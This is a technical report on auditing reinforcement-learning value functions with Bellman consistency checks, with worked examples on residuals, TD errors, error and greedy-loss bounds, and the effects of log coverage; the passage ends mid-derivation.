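# Bellman consistency conditions as a tool for auditing learned value functions

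## What does the Bellman equation demand, and what can a checker see?

A value function estimates how much reward a decision-making system will collect from a given situation onward. Such estimates are central to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from rewards rather than from worked answers. True values obey the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each situation to the values of the situations that can follow it. Most people who use the equation use it for training, where an algorithm adjusts its estimates until they roughly obey it. An auditor who doesn't know the true values can also use it to look for places where the claimed values contradict one another.

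### States, rewards and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state, possibly at random. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each state. Many tasks come in episodes, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state, while others continue indefinitely.

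The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones scaled down by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it favours rewards that come sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. We can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step.

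Actions and next states can be random, so value functions measure expected return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. V and Q can refer to either the true values or a network's estimates of them, so V^π and Q^π will denote the true values of a policy π.

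Agents learn values because a good value function lets them look up long-term return instead of working it out each time. An agent with Q can compare the available actions and take the one with the highest value. If Q is the true Q^π, the resulting policy does at least as well as π from every state. A planner can look a few moves ahead and use V to estimate the return after that. In many training methods, a critic, meaning a value function trained alongside the policy, supplies a baseline for judging how well an action turned out, which reduces the noise in learning.

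All of these uses are current. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes a line of work in which a learned Q function picks among a language model's candidate actions at each step, on tasks such as software engineering. In robotics, *V-VLAPS* (2026) adds a value network of about 2.4 million parameters to a much larger robot-control model and uses its estimates to guide a tree search. The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions. Its critic scores only the final state of each imagined plan, and the planner revises the whole plan to improve that score, so an error in the critic's score can distort every action in the plan.

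The guarantee about picking the highest Q covers only true values, and there are good reasons to doubt learned ones. *Value as Memory* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, points out that a critic fitted to a fixed or occasionally refreshed dataset can become outdated as the robot starts to meet different situations. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) compared learned predictions with the real environment, using agents that predict a whole distribution of returns rather than an average. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, 40–95% of the strongest risk trade-offs implied by those predictions were provably false. The audit tested uncertainty rather than average value, and it relied on state-by-state ground truth, which most checkers do not have.

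### The equation for a fixed policy and for the best one

The return has a simple recursive structure. The return from now equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy π:

V^π(s) = E[r + γV^π(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation E averages over the policy's choice of action and the environment's randomness. A terminal state has value 0. The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator T^π, which takes any value function and recomputes each value from the immediate reward and the discounted values of the next states. The true value function is a fixed point of this operator, meaning that applying T^π leaves it unchanged. When γ is below 1, it is the only fixed point, and applying T^π repeatedly to any starting guess converges to it.

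Take the smallest useful example. State A leads to state B and pays nothing. Leaving B pays 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the true value of B is 1 and the true value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. (These are the last two cells of a corridor that Murphy uses to illustrate the effect of discounting.)

The second form of the equation describes the best possible policy. It replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum:

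V*(s) = max over a of E[r + γV*(s′)]

The two forms are different tests, so checking values requires knowing which form they should satisfy. Suppose A offers a second action, which quits at once for a reward of 0.5. The best policy still goes on to B, so V*(A) = 0.9. For a policy that tosses a fair coin between quitting and going on, the true value at A is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. A claimed value of 0.9 therefore satisfies the equation for the best policy but is 0.2 too high to satisfy the equation for the coin-tossing policy.

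There is a practical difference as well. To test V* at a state, the checker needs to know what every action there would lead to, since any of them might attain the maximum. The action-value version is easier to work with:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is now over claimed values at the next state, which the checker can query. The checker can begin testing with a record of one action and its outcome.

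### Value error, Bellman residual and TD error

Three quantities are easy to confuse, and much of the difficulty of auditing values comes from the differences between them. The definitions and sign conventions below follow *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022), applied to V for simplicity.

The value error is the estimate minus the true expected return, V(s) − V^π(s). A checker would ideally measure this error, but Fujimoto and colleagues call it "often unmeasurable" because the true values can't be obtained without access to the underlying decision process.

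The Bellman residual, V(s) − (T^πV)(s), is a state's estimated value minus the value recomputed from the estimate using the Bellman equation. Many sources call it the Bellman error. It is calculated from estimated values, rewards and next-state probabilities, so it doesn't require the true values.

The temporal difference (TD) error, V(s) − (r + γV(s′)), is the residual for one observed transition, so a checker can compute it from a single line of a log.

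With the estimate first, a positive error means that V(s) is higher than the next step supports. Murphy and many textbooks write the TD error the other way round, as r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is convenient in training because its sign shows which way to move the estimate. The rest of this report uses the estimate-first order.

Suppose a network gives 2 for A and 1 for B. The residual at A is 2 − (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.1, and the residual at B is 1 − 1 = 0. The checker finds the contradiction at A without being given A's true value, which is 0.9. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the reward implied by a value function as the one-step reward that would make the Bellman equation hold. Here the network's values would be right if moving from A to B gave a reward of 1.1, but the actual reward is 0.

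In this case the residual at A happens to equal the value error, 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, but only because the value for B is correct. Fujimoto and colleagues give the general relation:

residual(s) = value error(s) − γ × expected value error(s′)

So the residual is a difference between errors. If the network had given 2 for both states, the value error at A would still be 1.1, but the residual there would drop to 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the larger residual, 2 − 1 = 1, would be at B.

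When the environment and the policy are both deterministic, the TD error equals the residual. Otherwise, only the average TD error at a state equals the residual. If leaving B gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 1, the true value of B is still 1, but every logged transition out of B has a TD error of +1 or −1 even when the value function is correct. Averaging removes this noise from the signed errors but not from their squares, which makes the mean squared residual, the usual summary, hard to estimate.

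### Checking without an answer key

Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the general situation in which nobody can say exactly what a program's output should be. One response is metamorphic testing, in which the tester specifies a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, uses this technique, and the paper states that satisfying such relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

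Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply the idea to systems whose individual decisions people cannot grade, including chess engines stronger than any human. In forecasting, for example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) places such tests within scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge, and adds that they also help when the truth is available in principle but takes more resources to obtain than a consistency check.

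The Bellman equation gives a consistency condition for values that is stricter than most consistency rules, which many wrong answers can satisfy. Fujimoto and colleagues restate a standard result that the Bellman residual is zero at every state and action if and only if the value error is zero at every state and action. Complete consistency would therefore mean complete accuracy. However, a checker of any large system sees only a sample of states and actions, so it can't verify that the residual is zero at all of them.

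A violation, by contrast, needs only one place. If the residual at some state is not zero, then the value error cannot be zero both there and at all the states that may follow. The proof does assume that the checker has the right rewards, policy and discount factor. (Values that are correct for γ = 1 will fail a test run with γ = 0.9.)

The violation doesn't show which value is wrong. Suppose a checker has seen only the step from A to B, and the claimed values are 2 and 1. A's value might need to be 0.9, or A's might be right and B's should be about 2.22, since 0.9 × 2.22 is roughly 2. Both could also be wrong. A residual of 1.1 does mean that at least one of the two values is off by about 0.58 or more. To narrow it down further, the checker has to look at what happens after B. In this example, the episode ends there with a reward of 1, so B's value is 1 and the error is in A's. That takes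 only one more observation, but in a game or a conversation the chain may run for hundreds of steps before it reaches anything the checker can take as given.

### Four levels of access

What a Bellman check can establish depends heavily on how the checker is allowed to interact with the environment. Theorists have classified the kinds of access a learning algorithm can have, notably in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025), and the same distinctions apply to a checker. In all four cases below, the checker can also get the claimed value of any state it can describe.

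1. Logged transitions. The checker has a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states, usually produced by some other policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, name clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as typical cases: people are part of the environment, nobody has an accurate simulator of them, and experiments can do harm. The checker can compute TD errors on the recorded transitions. To test Q for a policy other than the one that made the log, it must also know what that policy would do in each next state. About situations missing from the log it learns nothing directly.

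2. Permission to run the policy. The checker can start an episode, let the policy act and watch the result. This opens a second route to the truth, the Monte Carlo estimate, which averages the returns from several runs and needs no Bellman equation at all. But each run begins wherever the environment begins. If a suspicious value belongs to a rare state deep in an episode, the checker has to wait for the policy to wander back there. Nor is this level better than a log in every respect, since a log made by other policies may contain states that the audited policy hardly ever visits.

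3. A simulator that can be reset to any state. The checker can now return to the suspicious state as often as it likes, draw several independent next states from it, or run the policy from there to the end. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mention robot simulators and games as realistic cases. They separate a "generative model", which accepts any state and action, from a "local simulator", which can go back only to states it has already encountered. The weaker version is often easy to arrange: *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that saving the simulator's state is enough, and that states reached in this way are at least known to be plausible. A checker free to request any state may ask for one that could never occur.

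4. The full transition rules. The checker knows the probability of every next state and the reward for every step, so it can calculate residuals exactly instead of sampling them. With few enough states it can skip the audit altogether, because the Bellman equation for a fixed policy is then a system of linear equations, one for each state, and solving it gives the true values. In large problems that is out of the question. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a program can list every position that may follow a given one, but no computer can sweep through all the positions there are. A checker there can test any single value against its successors exactly and still has to choose which ones to test.

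Access at the third level includes most of what the second offers. As Li (2025) observes in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, someone with a generative model can reproduce an ordinary episode by querying the model once per step. Ordinary episodes can't replace a generative model, because when next states are random, no number of runs from the starting state guarantees a second visit to a particular intermediate state.

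## If every state nearly passes, how wrong can the values be?

Suppose a checker knows the full transition rules, has calculated the exact residual in every state, and finds that none exceeds some small number C in absolute value. Auditors rarely have this much information, but some test environments come close to providing it. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) choose a value function and a policy first, then construct dynamics and costs that make the pair optimal. With each environment they record the largest residual, the states on which they checked it and the numerical tolerance, so an outsider can reload the environment and repeat the calculation. However, the errors in the values can be larger than the residuals. How much larger depends on the discount factor, and for common settings the difference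 can be large.

### Why the equation has only one solution

Take any two value functions U and V, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. Now apply T^π to both. The immediate rewards are the same, so they cancel, which leaves

(T^πU)(s) − (T^πV)(s) = γ × expected [U(s′) − V(s′)]

If every gap is at most D, their average is also at most D, so multiplying by γ leaves the largest gap at most γD. An operator with this property is called a contraction. With γ = 0.9, two value functions that differ by up to 10 will differ by at most 9 after one application and 8.1 after two.

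The operator T for the best policy is also a contraction. It takes a maximum over actions instead of an average, but if corresponding entries in two lists differ by at most γD, the largest entries of the two lists also differ by at most γD.

Uniqueness follows at once. If U and V were both fixed points, applying the operator would leave the gap between them at D, but it must also shrink the gap to γD or less. With γ below 1, only D = 0 satisfies both. (Without discounting, this argument fails.)

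The true value function is a fixed point of T^π, so by the same property, applying T^π to an estimate multiplies its largest value error by at most γ. A checker with the full rules could therefore repair the values as well as test them by applying T^π repeatedly, although at γ = 0.99 it takes 69 sweeps through all the states to guarantee that the largest error has halved.

### From the largest residual to the largest value error

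Write e(s) for the value error in state s. Since V^π = T^πV^π, we can subtract one and add the other without changing anything:

V − T^πV = (V − V^π) − (T^πV − T^πV^π)

The first bracket is e(s). The second is the difference between two value functions after one application of the operator, which is γ times the expected difference at the next state. This proves the relation between residuals and value errors from the previous section:

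residual(s) = e(s) − γ × expected e(s′)

Both bounds come from this line. Let M be the size of the largest value error. The residual at any state is at most M + γM, so C ≤ (1 + γ)M. Moving the last term to the other side gives e(s) = residual(s) + γ × expected e(s′), which is at most C + γM in size, so M ≤ C + γM. Together:

C/(1 + γ) ≤ largest value error ≤ C/(1 − γ)

The argument uses only the contraction property, so the same bounds hold for V* and its operator T.

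For γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the largest value error lies between about 0.5 and 100. This range can't be narrowed, because Fujimoto and colleagues give examples that reach both ends. Adding 100 to the true value of every state reaches the upper end, since the residual is then 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 everywhere. Two states that lead to each other forever reach the lower end if one value is 0.5025 too high and the other is 0.5025 too low. The residuals are then 0.5025 + 0.99 × 0.5025 = 1 in the first state and −1 in the second.

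### Why errors of the same sign cancel

The residuals in these two examples are equally large, but the value errors differ by a factor of about 200 because neighbouring errors have the same sign in one example and opposite signs in the other. A residual is the error at one state minus most of the error at the next, so errors with the same sign largely cancel, while errors with opposite signs add up.

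With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every true value leaves a residual of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Suppose instead that each value is wrong by +1 or −1 at random. If every state has a single successor, the errors at a state and its successor have the same sign half the time, giving a residual of size 0.01. They have opposite signs the other half, giving a size of 1.99, so the average is 1. If a state has many possible successors, their errors roughly cancel and the size of the residual stays close to 1. Every value is wrong by exactly 1 in both cases, but the typical residual is 100 times larger when the signs are random.

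Values with a smaller average residual can even have larger errors. Fujimoto and colleagues compare a constant error with a random one. In their construction with γ = 0.99, values that are too high by 100 everywhere have a residual of 1, while values with random errors of plus or minus 1.99 have an average residual of 1.99. The first set has about half the average residual of the second, but its errors are about 50 times as large.

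A checker who has all the residuals can do better than look at their sizes. Substituting the formula for e(s) into itself again and again gives

e(s) = expected [residual(s₀) + γ residual(s₁) + γ² residual(s₂) + …]

where s₀ = s and the later states are those the policy goes on to visit. The value error is thus itself a value function, with residuals in the place of rewards. Residuals that alternate in sign mostly wash out along the way, while a residual of 0.01 that always has the same sign builds up to an error of 1. A long run of small residuals with the same sign should worry an auditor more than a few isolated large ones.

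Trained networks can come near both ends of the range. Fujimoto and colleagues fitted each value function to a single 1,000-step run of a simulated robot, so no relevant transition was missing. On the one-legged Hopper, a network trained to minimise the squared residual had an average value error 77 times its average residual. Networks trained directly on observed returns had ratios of 1.4 on Hopper and 0.72 on the Humanoid task.

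### What the errors cost in decisions

When a system uses values to choose actions, its loss may be smaller or larger than the value errors suggest. The simplest such system is a greedy policy, which in each state takes the action with the highest expected r + γV(s′). The relevant residual is now V − TV, where T takes the maximum over actions, and C is again its largest absolute value.

Let π be the greedy policy. By the upper bound above, V is within C/(1 − γ) of the best possible value V* in every state. Because π always takes the action that attains the maximum, T^πV equals TV. So V has exactly the same residuals when the checker tests it as the value function of π, and it must also lie within C/(1 − γ) of V^π. Two functions that both lie within that distance of V can be at most twice that distance apart:

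V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2C/(1 − γ)

Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird derived this bound in a 1993 technical report and presented it at a workshop in 1994 (Williams and Baird (1994), *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions*). For γ = 0.99 and C = 1, it allows a loss of up to 200.

Losses almost that large can happen. Suppose an agent must choose once between two states and then stay in the chosen one forever. The good state gives a reward of 2 per step and has a true value of 200, while the bad state gives no reward and has a true value of 0. If a network assigns both a value of 100, the residual is 100 − (2 + 99) = −1 in the good state and 100 − 99 = 1 in the bad one. Because the estimated values are equal, a greedy agent may pick the bad state and lose 0.99 × 200 = 198. A tiny increase in the bad state's estimated value would ensure that the agent picks it,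 and would hardly change the residuals.

*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) starts from the value error instead. If V is within ε of V* at every state, the greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). V may overrate the outcome of an inferior action by ε and underrate the outcome of the best action by ε. Both outcomes lie one step in the future, so these errors are discounted by γ, and the inferior action can look best only if it is worse by at most 2γε. The agent can repeat a mistake of that size at every step, which gives the factor of 1/(1 − γ).

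Singh and Yee's theorem is useful to a designer who wants to know whether a good approximation of V* is good enough to act on. It is less useful to an auditor, who cannot calculate ε without V*. Singh and Yee acknowledge this, crediting Williams and Baird with the point, and suggest replacing ε with C/(1 − γ). But that introduces the factor 1/(1 − γ) a second time, so with γ = 0.99 and C = 1 the bound is 19,800, compared with 200 when it is derived directly from C.

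### When a shift in all the values is harmless

The greedy bound can also greatly overstate the loss. If every value is too high by 100, every action's score rises by 99 and the ranking of actions stays the same. The greedy policy is therefore still optimal, although the bound allows a loss of 200.

Petrik and Zilberstein (2011), in *Robust Approximate Bilinear Programming for Value Function Approximation*, put this fact to use. Adding a constant c to all values changes every residual by (1 − γ)c and leaves the greedy policy alone. If the residuals run from 0 to C, a suitable shift makes them run from −C/2 to C/2, which halves the largest one and therefore halves the bound. More generally, a checker can centre the residuals before applying the bound, and the loss is then at most

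(highest residual − lowest residual)/(1 − γ)

Only the spread of the residuals matters for decisions, not their common level. If all the values are 100 too high, the spread is zero, so the bound on the loss is also zero. In the example with the good and bad states, the residuals already run from −1 to 1, so shifting all the values by the same amount can't improve the bound.

The shift is harmless only if it includes every state, which is impossible in tasks that end, because the value of a terminal state has to stay at 0. In the earlier example, the agent in state A can quit for 0.5 or go on to B, which is worth 1. If we subtract 1 from the values of A and B but leave the terminal state at 0, going on scores 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the agent quits and gets 0.5 instead of 0.9. A shift can also do harm when someone reads the value as a forecast, for example to decide whether a plan is worth starting.

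### Long horizons

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the task, and it multiplies every upper bound. For a largest residual of 1:

| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Largest value error | Greatest greedy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 to 10 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.50 to 100 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.50 to 1,000 | 2,000 |

Tasks with a fixed number of steps follow the same pattern. *CC-AOS* (2026) treats optimal stopping, where the only decision at each step is whether to stop or continue. In these problems, the value error is at most the sum of the largest residual at each remaining step, and the greedy loss is at most twice a similar sum. With a hundred steps and residuals of up to 1, these bounds are again 100 and 200. An advantage of adding up the steps separately is that a large residual at one step counts only once.

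Van Roy (2005), in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, uses 0.99 as a representative discount factor γ and notes that bounds of this kind become very large at that value. Loose proofs are not always the reason. For a training method that gives every state in a group the same value, Van Roy states a bound that depends even more steeply on γ and reports examples that come arbitrarily close to it.

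However, returns also grow with the horizon. An agent that earns about 1 per step has a value of about 100 at γ = 0.99, so an error of 1 is only 1% of that value. Van Roy therefore multiplies losses by 1 − γ, which converts a total loss into roughly a loss per step. On that scale, the greedy bound is 2C. If rewards are around 1 per step and no residual exceeds 0.01, the greedy policy loses at most about 2% of the available return, whatever the horizon.

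Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, compares the residual in each state with the cost of being there. The paper considers the control of physical systems in continuous time, with undiscounted costs to minimise. If the residual in every state is at most a fraction ε of the cost there, the estimated value is within a fraction ε of the true one, and the resulting controller's cost exceeds the best possible cost by at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε), or about 2% when ε = 1%. Neither bound depends on the horizon. The same reasoning applies to value functions for a fixed policy with discounted costs, because the value error is a sum of residuals along the path, and if each is at most 1% of the cost at that step, their sum is at most 1% of the total. Liu also shows that an absolute limit on the residual would not be enough, giving an example in which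 the residual stays below any chosen limit but still adds up to infinity.

Neither version helps much when rewards are rare. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for a win at the end and nothing before, Liu's condition would require a residual of exactly zero at every earlier move. Under the absolute bound with γ = 0.99, residuals of 0.01 are compatible with a value error of 1, the full difference between losing and winning. Guaranteeing values within 0.05 would require every residual to be below 0.0005, or below 0.00005 at γ = 0.999.

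These are worst cases, and Petrik and Zilberstein call the standard greedy bounds "often overly conservative", partly because they ignore where the agent starts. Wainwright and a co-author (2024) study tasks with continuous states and actions in which small changes to the values or the policy have only small effects on the Bellman operator and on which states the agent visits. Under those conditions, the greedy loss shrinks with the square of the residual, so a residual ten times smaller makes the loss about a hundred times smaller. An auditor would have to show that the conditions hold before relying on this result.

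Choosing a smaller γ would tighten all the absolute bounds, but it would also give distant rewards less weight in the loss. Singh and Yee warn that a policy can lose little discounted return and still be far from succeeding at the task. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away. With γ = 0.9, that reward is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

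## What does a small residual on sampled data show?

The bounds in the previous section use the largest residual over all states. An auditor with a log or a batch of episodes has only a sample, and will usually report an average. How much a small average proves depends on which states were sampled and whether positive and negative residuals can cancel.

### Which residuals count

We have already seen that the value error at a state is the expected discounted sum of the residuals along the policy's path. We can rewrite that sum as an average. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so after multiplication by 1 − γ they add up to 1. The rescaled weights give the policy's occupancy, which is how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. Hence

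value error(s) = 1/(1 − γ) × average residual over the occupancy from s

Fujimoto and colleagues prove this for every state and action. Jiang and Xie state it for the average over starting states, where the left-hand side is the claimed starting value minus the policy's true expected return, and stress that the average is "without any absolute value or square". (Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, use a matching identity for learned world models.)

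In the two-step example with γ = 0.9, the occupancy from A puts a weight of 0.1 on A, 0.09 on B and 0.81 on the terminal state, where the residual is 0. Claimed values of 2 for A and 1 for B gave residuals of 1.1 and 0, so the weighted average is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11. Claimed values of 2 for both gave residuals of 0.2 and 1, so the weighted average is again 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.11. Multiplying by 10 gives 1.1 in both cases, which is the error in A's value.

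The checker only needs to examine states the policy can reach, because the others have no weight in the identity. Even a huge residual in an unreachable state doesn't make the claimed starting value wrong. If the residual is zero at every state and action the policy can reach, the values there are exactly right, regardless of the residuals elsewhere.

### Adding up the errors along an episode

A checker who can run the policy sees TD errors rather than residuals. Suppose the checker records one complete episode, discounts each TD error by the number of steps before it, and adds them up:

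[V(s₀) − r₀ − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − r₁ − γV(s₂)] + γ²[V(s₂) − r₂ − γV(s₃)] + …

The term −γV(s₁) in the first bracket cancels γV(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. The terminal state has value 0, so the sum is

V(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

This sum equals the estimated starting value minus the observed return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues derive the same sum with the opposite sign in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), as part of a method for training policies.

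For example, suppose B gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the claimed values are 2 for A and 1 for B. In an episode where the reward is 2, the TD errors are 1.1 and −1, and their discounted sum is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. The observed return from A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so A's claimed value minus the return is also 0.2. In an episode where the reward is 0, both calculations give 2. The average over the two outcomes is 1.1, which is the true error in A's claimed value.

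A full audit on the policy's own episodes is equivalent to Monte Carlo evaluation. The two calculations agree in every episode, so they are equally noisy and need the same number of runs. The intermediate values have no effect on the total, so a checker who only wants to test V(s₀) need not query them. The separate TD errors are still useful for diagnosis. If they average 1.1 at A and zero at B, the overstatement comes from the step out of A.

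### When the one-step form still helps

Many episodes are too long to finish. If the checker stops after k steps, the sum of discounted TD errors is

V(s₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ))

The last term is a claimed value that stands in for the rewards after the segment ends. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) keeps such a term wherever a recorded segment stops before a terminal state. An error in this term matters less as the segment gets longer. With γ = 0.99, its weight γᵏ is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.007 after 500. If all true and claimed values lie between 0 and 100, an error in the last value therefore shifts the estimate from a 500-step segment by less than 0.7, apart from sampling noise. In a ten-step segment the last value has a weight of 0.90, so the check tests little more than whether two claimed values agree.

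The one-step form can also make better use of data when many starting states lead to the same later state. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) gives the example of a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Visitors either leave or click through to the same checkout page, where a few of them buy. Monte Carlo evaluation of one version uses only the sales to people who saw that version. The Bellman equation splits a version's value into its click rate and the value of the checkout page, so we can use visitors from all 100 versions to estimate the checkout page's value.

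Suppose each version has 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click and 10% of those buy. Each version then has about five sales, so its direct estimate has a standard error of about 45%. Splitting the estimate cuts that to about 14%, because 5,000 people across all versions reached the checkout. Cheikhi and Russo also simulated a 120-step process with five states at each step. With 2,000 recorded runs, the consistency-based estimates of a state's value had about a fifth of the mean squared error of Monte Carlo estimates. For the difference in value between two starting states, the improvement was up to a hundredfold.

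In the theory, the gain depends on how often paths from different starting points reach the same states, and there is no gain if they never do. The method also assumes that the shared state contains everything relevant. If people who saw a misleading page abandon the checkout more often, pooling them with everyone else gives the wrong value for that page, and more data won't correct the error. Monte Carlo estimates don't have this problem.

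The third use is auditing a policy with a log from a different policy. Jiang and Xie describe a task with one state and two actions, where the logging policy picks actions at random. If the audited policy always takes the first action, the probability that a logged episode matches it for all 20 steps is about one in a million, so whole returns are almost useless. But half of the transitions use the first action, and the checker can test the Bellman equation on each of them.

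### Signed averages and squared averages

Training software usually reports squared errors, which drop the sign that the identity depends on. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the residual is 0.1 at every step. The claimed value is then 0.1 × 100 = 10 too high, yet the mean squared residual is only 0.01. If the residuals instead alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, the mean squared residual is the same, but the claimed value is off by only about 0.05.

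A squared average does give an upper bound. An average can't be larger in size than the root mean square, so over the policy's own occupancy

size of value error ≤ √(mean squared residual)/(1 − γ)

The constant residual of 0.1 reaches this bound exactly. To guarantee a starting value within 1 of the truth at γ = 0.99, the checker would need a mean squared residual of 0.0001.

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier analyses often took absolute values of the residuals, which prevented positive and negative ones from cancelling. For this reason, one of the two methods they analyse averages the signed residuals.

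But cancellation can also hide errors. In the original two-step example, suppose the claimed values are 0.9 for A, which is correct, and 5 for B, which is 4 too high. The residuals are 0.9 − 4.5 = −3.6 at A and 5 − 1 = 4 at B. They cancel exactly over the occupancy from A, since −3.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 0. The signed average correctly indicates no error at A, but a planner that relied on B's value would be badly misled. The squared residuals, about 13 and 16, reveal the problem because they can't cancel. Averaging over several starting states can also cause cancellation, because the value may be too high at one start and too low at another.

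A compromise is to average signed residuals within groups. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* groups states with the same predicted value and requires the residuals in each group to average zero under the audited policy. This catches, for instance, a network whose high values are all too high and whose low values are all too low. True values always pass, but wrong ones can too, because errors may cancel within a group. In the extreme case, a network that gives every state the same value has only one group and passes if that value is the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ.

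The paper's bound on the value error has two parts. The first is the calibration error, which the checker can estimate from transitions. The second is the error that would remain if each distinct output of the network were replaced by the best possible number. Two states with the same output would still get the same number, so the second part may be large even when the first is zero.

### One missing transition

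When the log comes from another policy, some of the residuals in the identity may be missing altogether. Fujimoto and colleagues show the effect with two states. The first, s₀, leads to the second, s₁, and every reward is 0, so all true values are 0. The log contains the step from s₀ to s₁ and nothing else. Now claim a value of x for s₀ and x/γ for s₁. The residual on the logged step is

x − (0 + γ × x/γ) = 0

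for any x whatsoever. With γ = 0.99, claimed values of 99 and 100 pass perfectly, and the error at s₀ is 99. A million more copies of the same transition would make no difference.

If s₁ leads only back to itself, its residual is 100 − 99 = 1. Since 99% of the occupancy from s₀ falls on s₁, the identity gives a value error of 0.99 × 1 × 100 = 99. All of this error comes from the residual at s₁, which the log doesn't include.

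The logged residual can also be large at a state whose value is exactly right. If the claimed values are 0 for s₀ and −100 for s₁, the logged residual is 99, although the value at s₀ is correct.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the policy can lead from a logged state-action pair to one missing from the log, some value function has zero residual on all the data but an error of any chosen size at a logged pair. The proof shows only that such functions exist, but training can produce them. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, a network can assign the missing successor pairs whatever values make the observed residuals vanish. Fujimoto and colleagues found that networks did this on standard benchmarks.

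A missing action weakens the audit as much as a missing state does. Suppose a hospital's records include thousands of patients in some condition, but none of them received the drug that the audited policy would prescribe. The residual for every earlier decision that leads to that condition depends on the estimated value of prescribing the drug, but no transition in the records tests that estimate.

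### How well the log covers the policy

A state that matters to the policy is more often rare in the log than missing from it, and a rare state's residual hardly affects the average. Suppose the audited policy spends all its time in a state that makes up 1% of the log, and the residual is 0.1 there and 0 everywhere else. The mean squared residual on the log is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the data came from the policy itself, this would guarantee an error of at most 1 at γ = 0.99, but the actual error is 10.

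Jiang and Xie measure coverage by dividing the policy's occupancy of each state and action by its frequency in the log and taking the largest ratio, which we can call K. In the example K is 100. No squared residual can have more than K times as much weight under the policy as it has in the log, so

error in the starting value ≤ √K/(1 − γ) × √(mean squared residual on the log)

The example reaches this bound, since 10 × 100 × 0.01 = 10. If the policy visits anything absent from the log, K is infinite and there is no bound, as in the two-state case. The error bound in *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) has a similar factor for distribution mismatch, although the method learns the rewards and transitions with modern generative models.

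With signed residuals, the checker can in principle correct for the mismatch. Xie and Jiang multiply each logged TD error by the ratio for its state and action. In the example, this turns a signed average of 0.001 into 0.1, the correct average over the policy's occupancy. But the ratios depend on where the policy would go, which a checker with only a log doesn't know. K is usually unknown for the same reason, so an auditor can't insert it into the bound.

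Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, avoid the policy's occupancy by asking for more from the data. They consider estimates of Q*, the action values of the best policy, and assume that every state and action has at least some probability p in the data. If the root mean squared residual, plus any error in estimating it, is at most b, then

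root mean squared value error ≤ b/(√p × (1 − γ))

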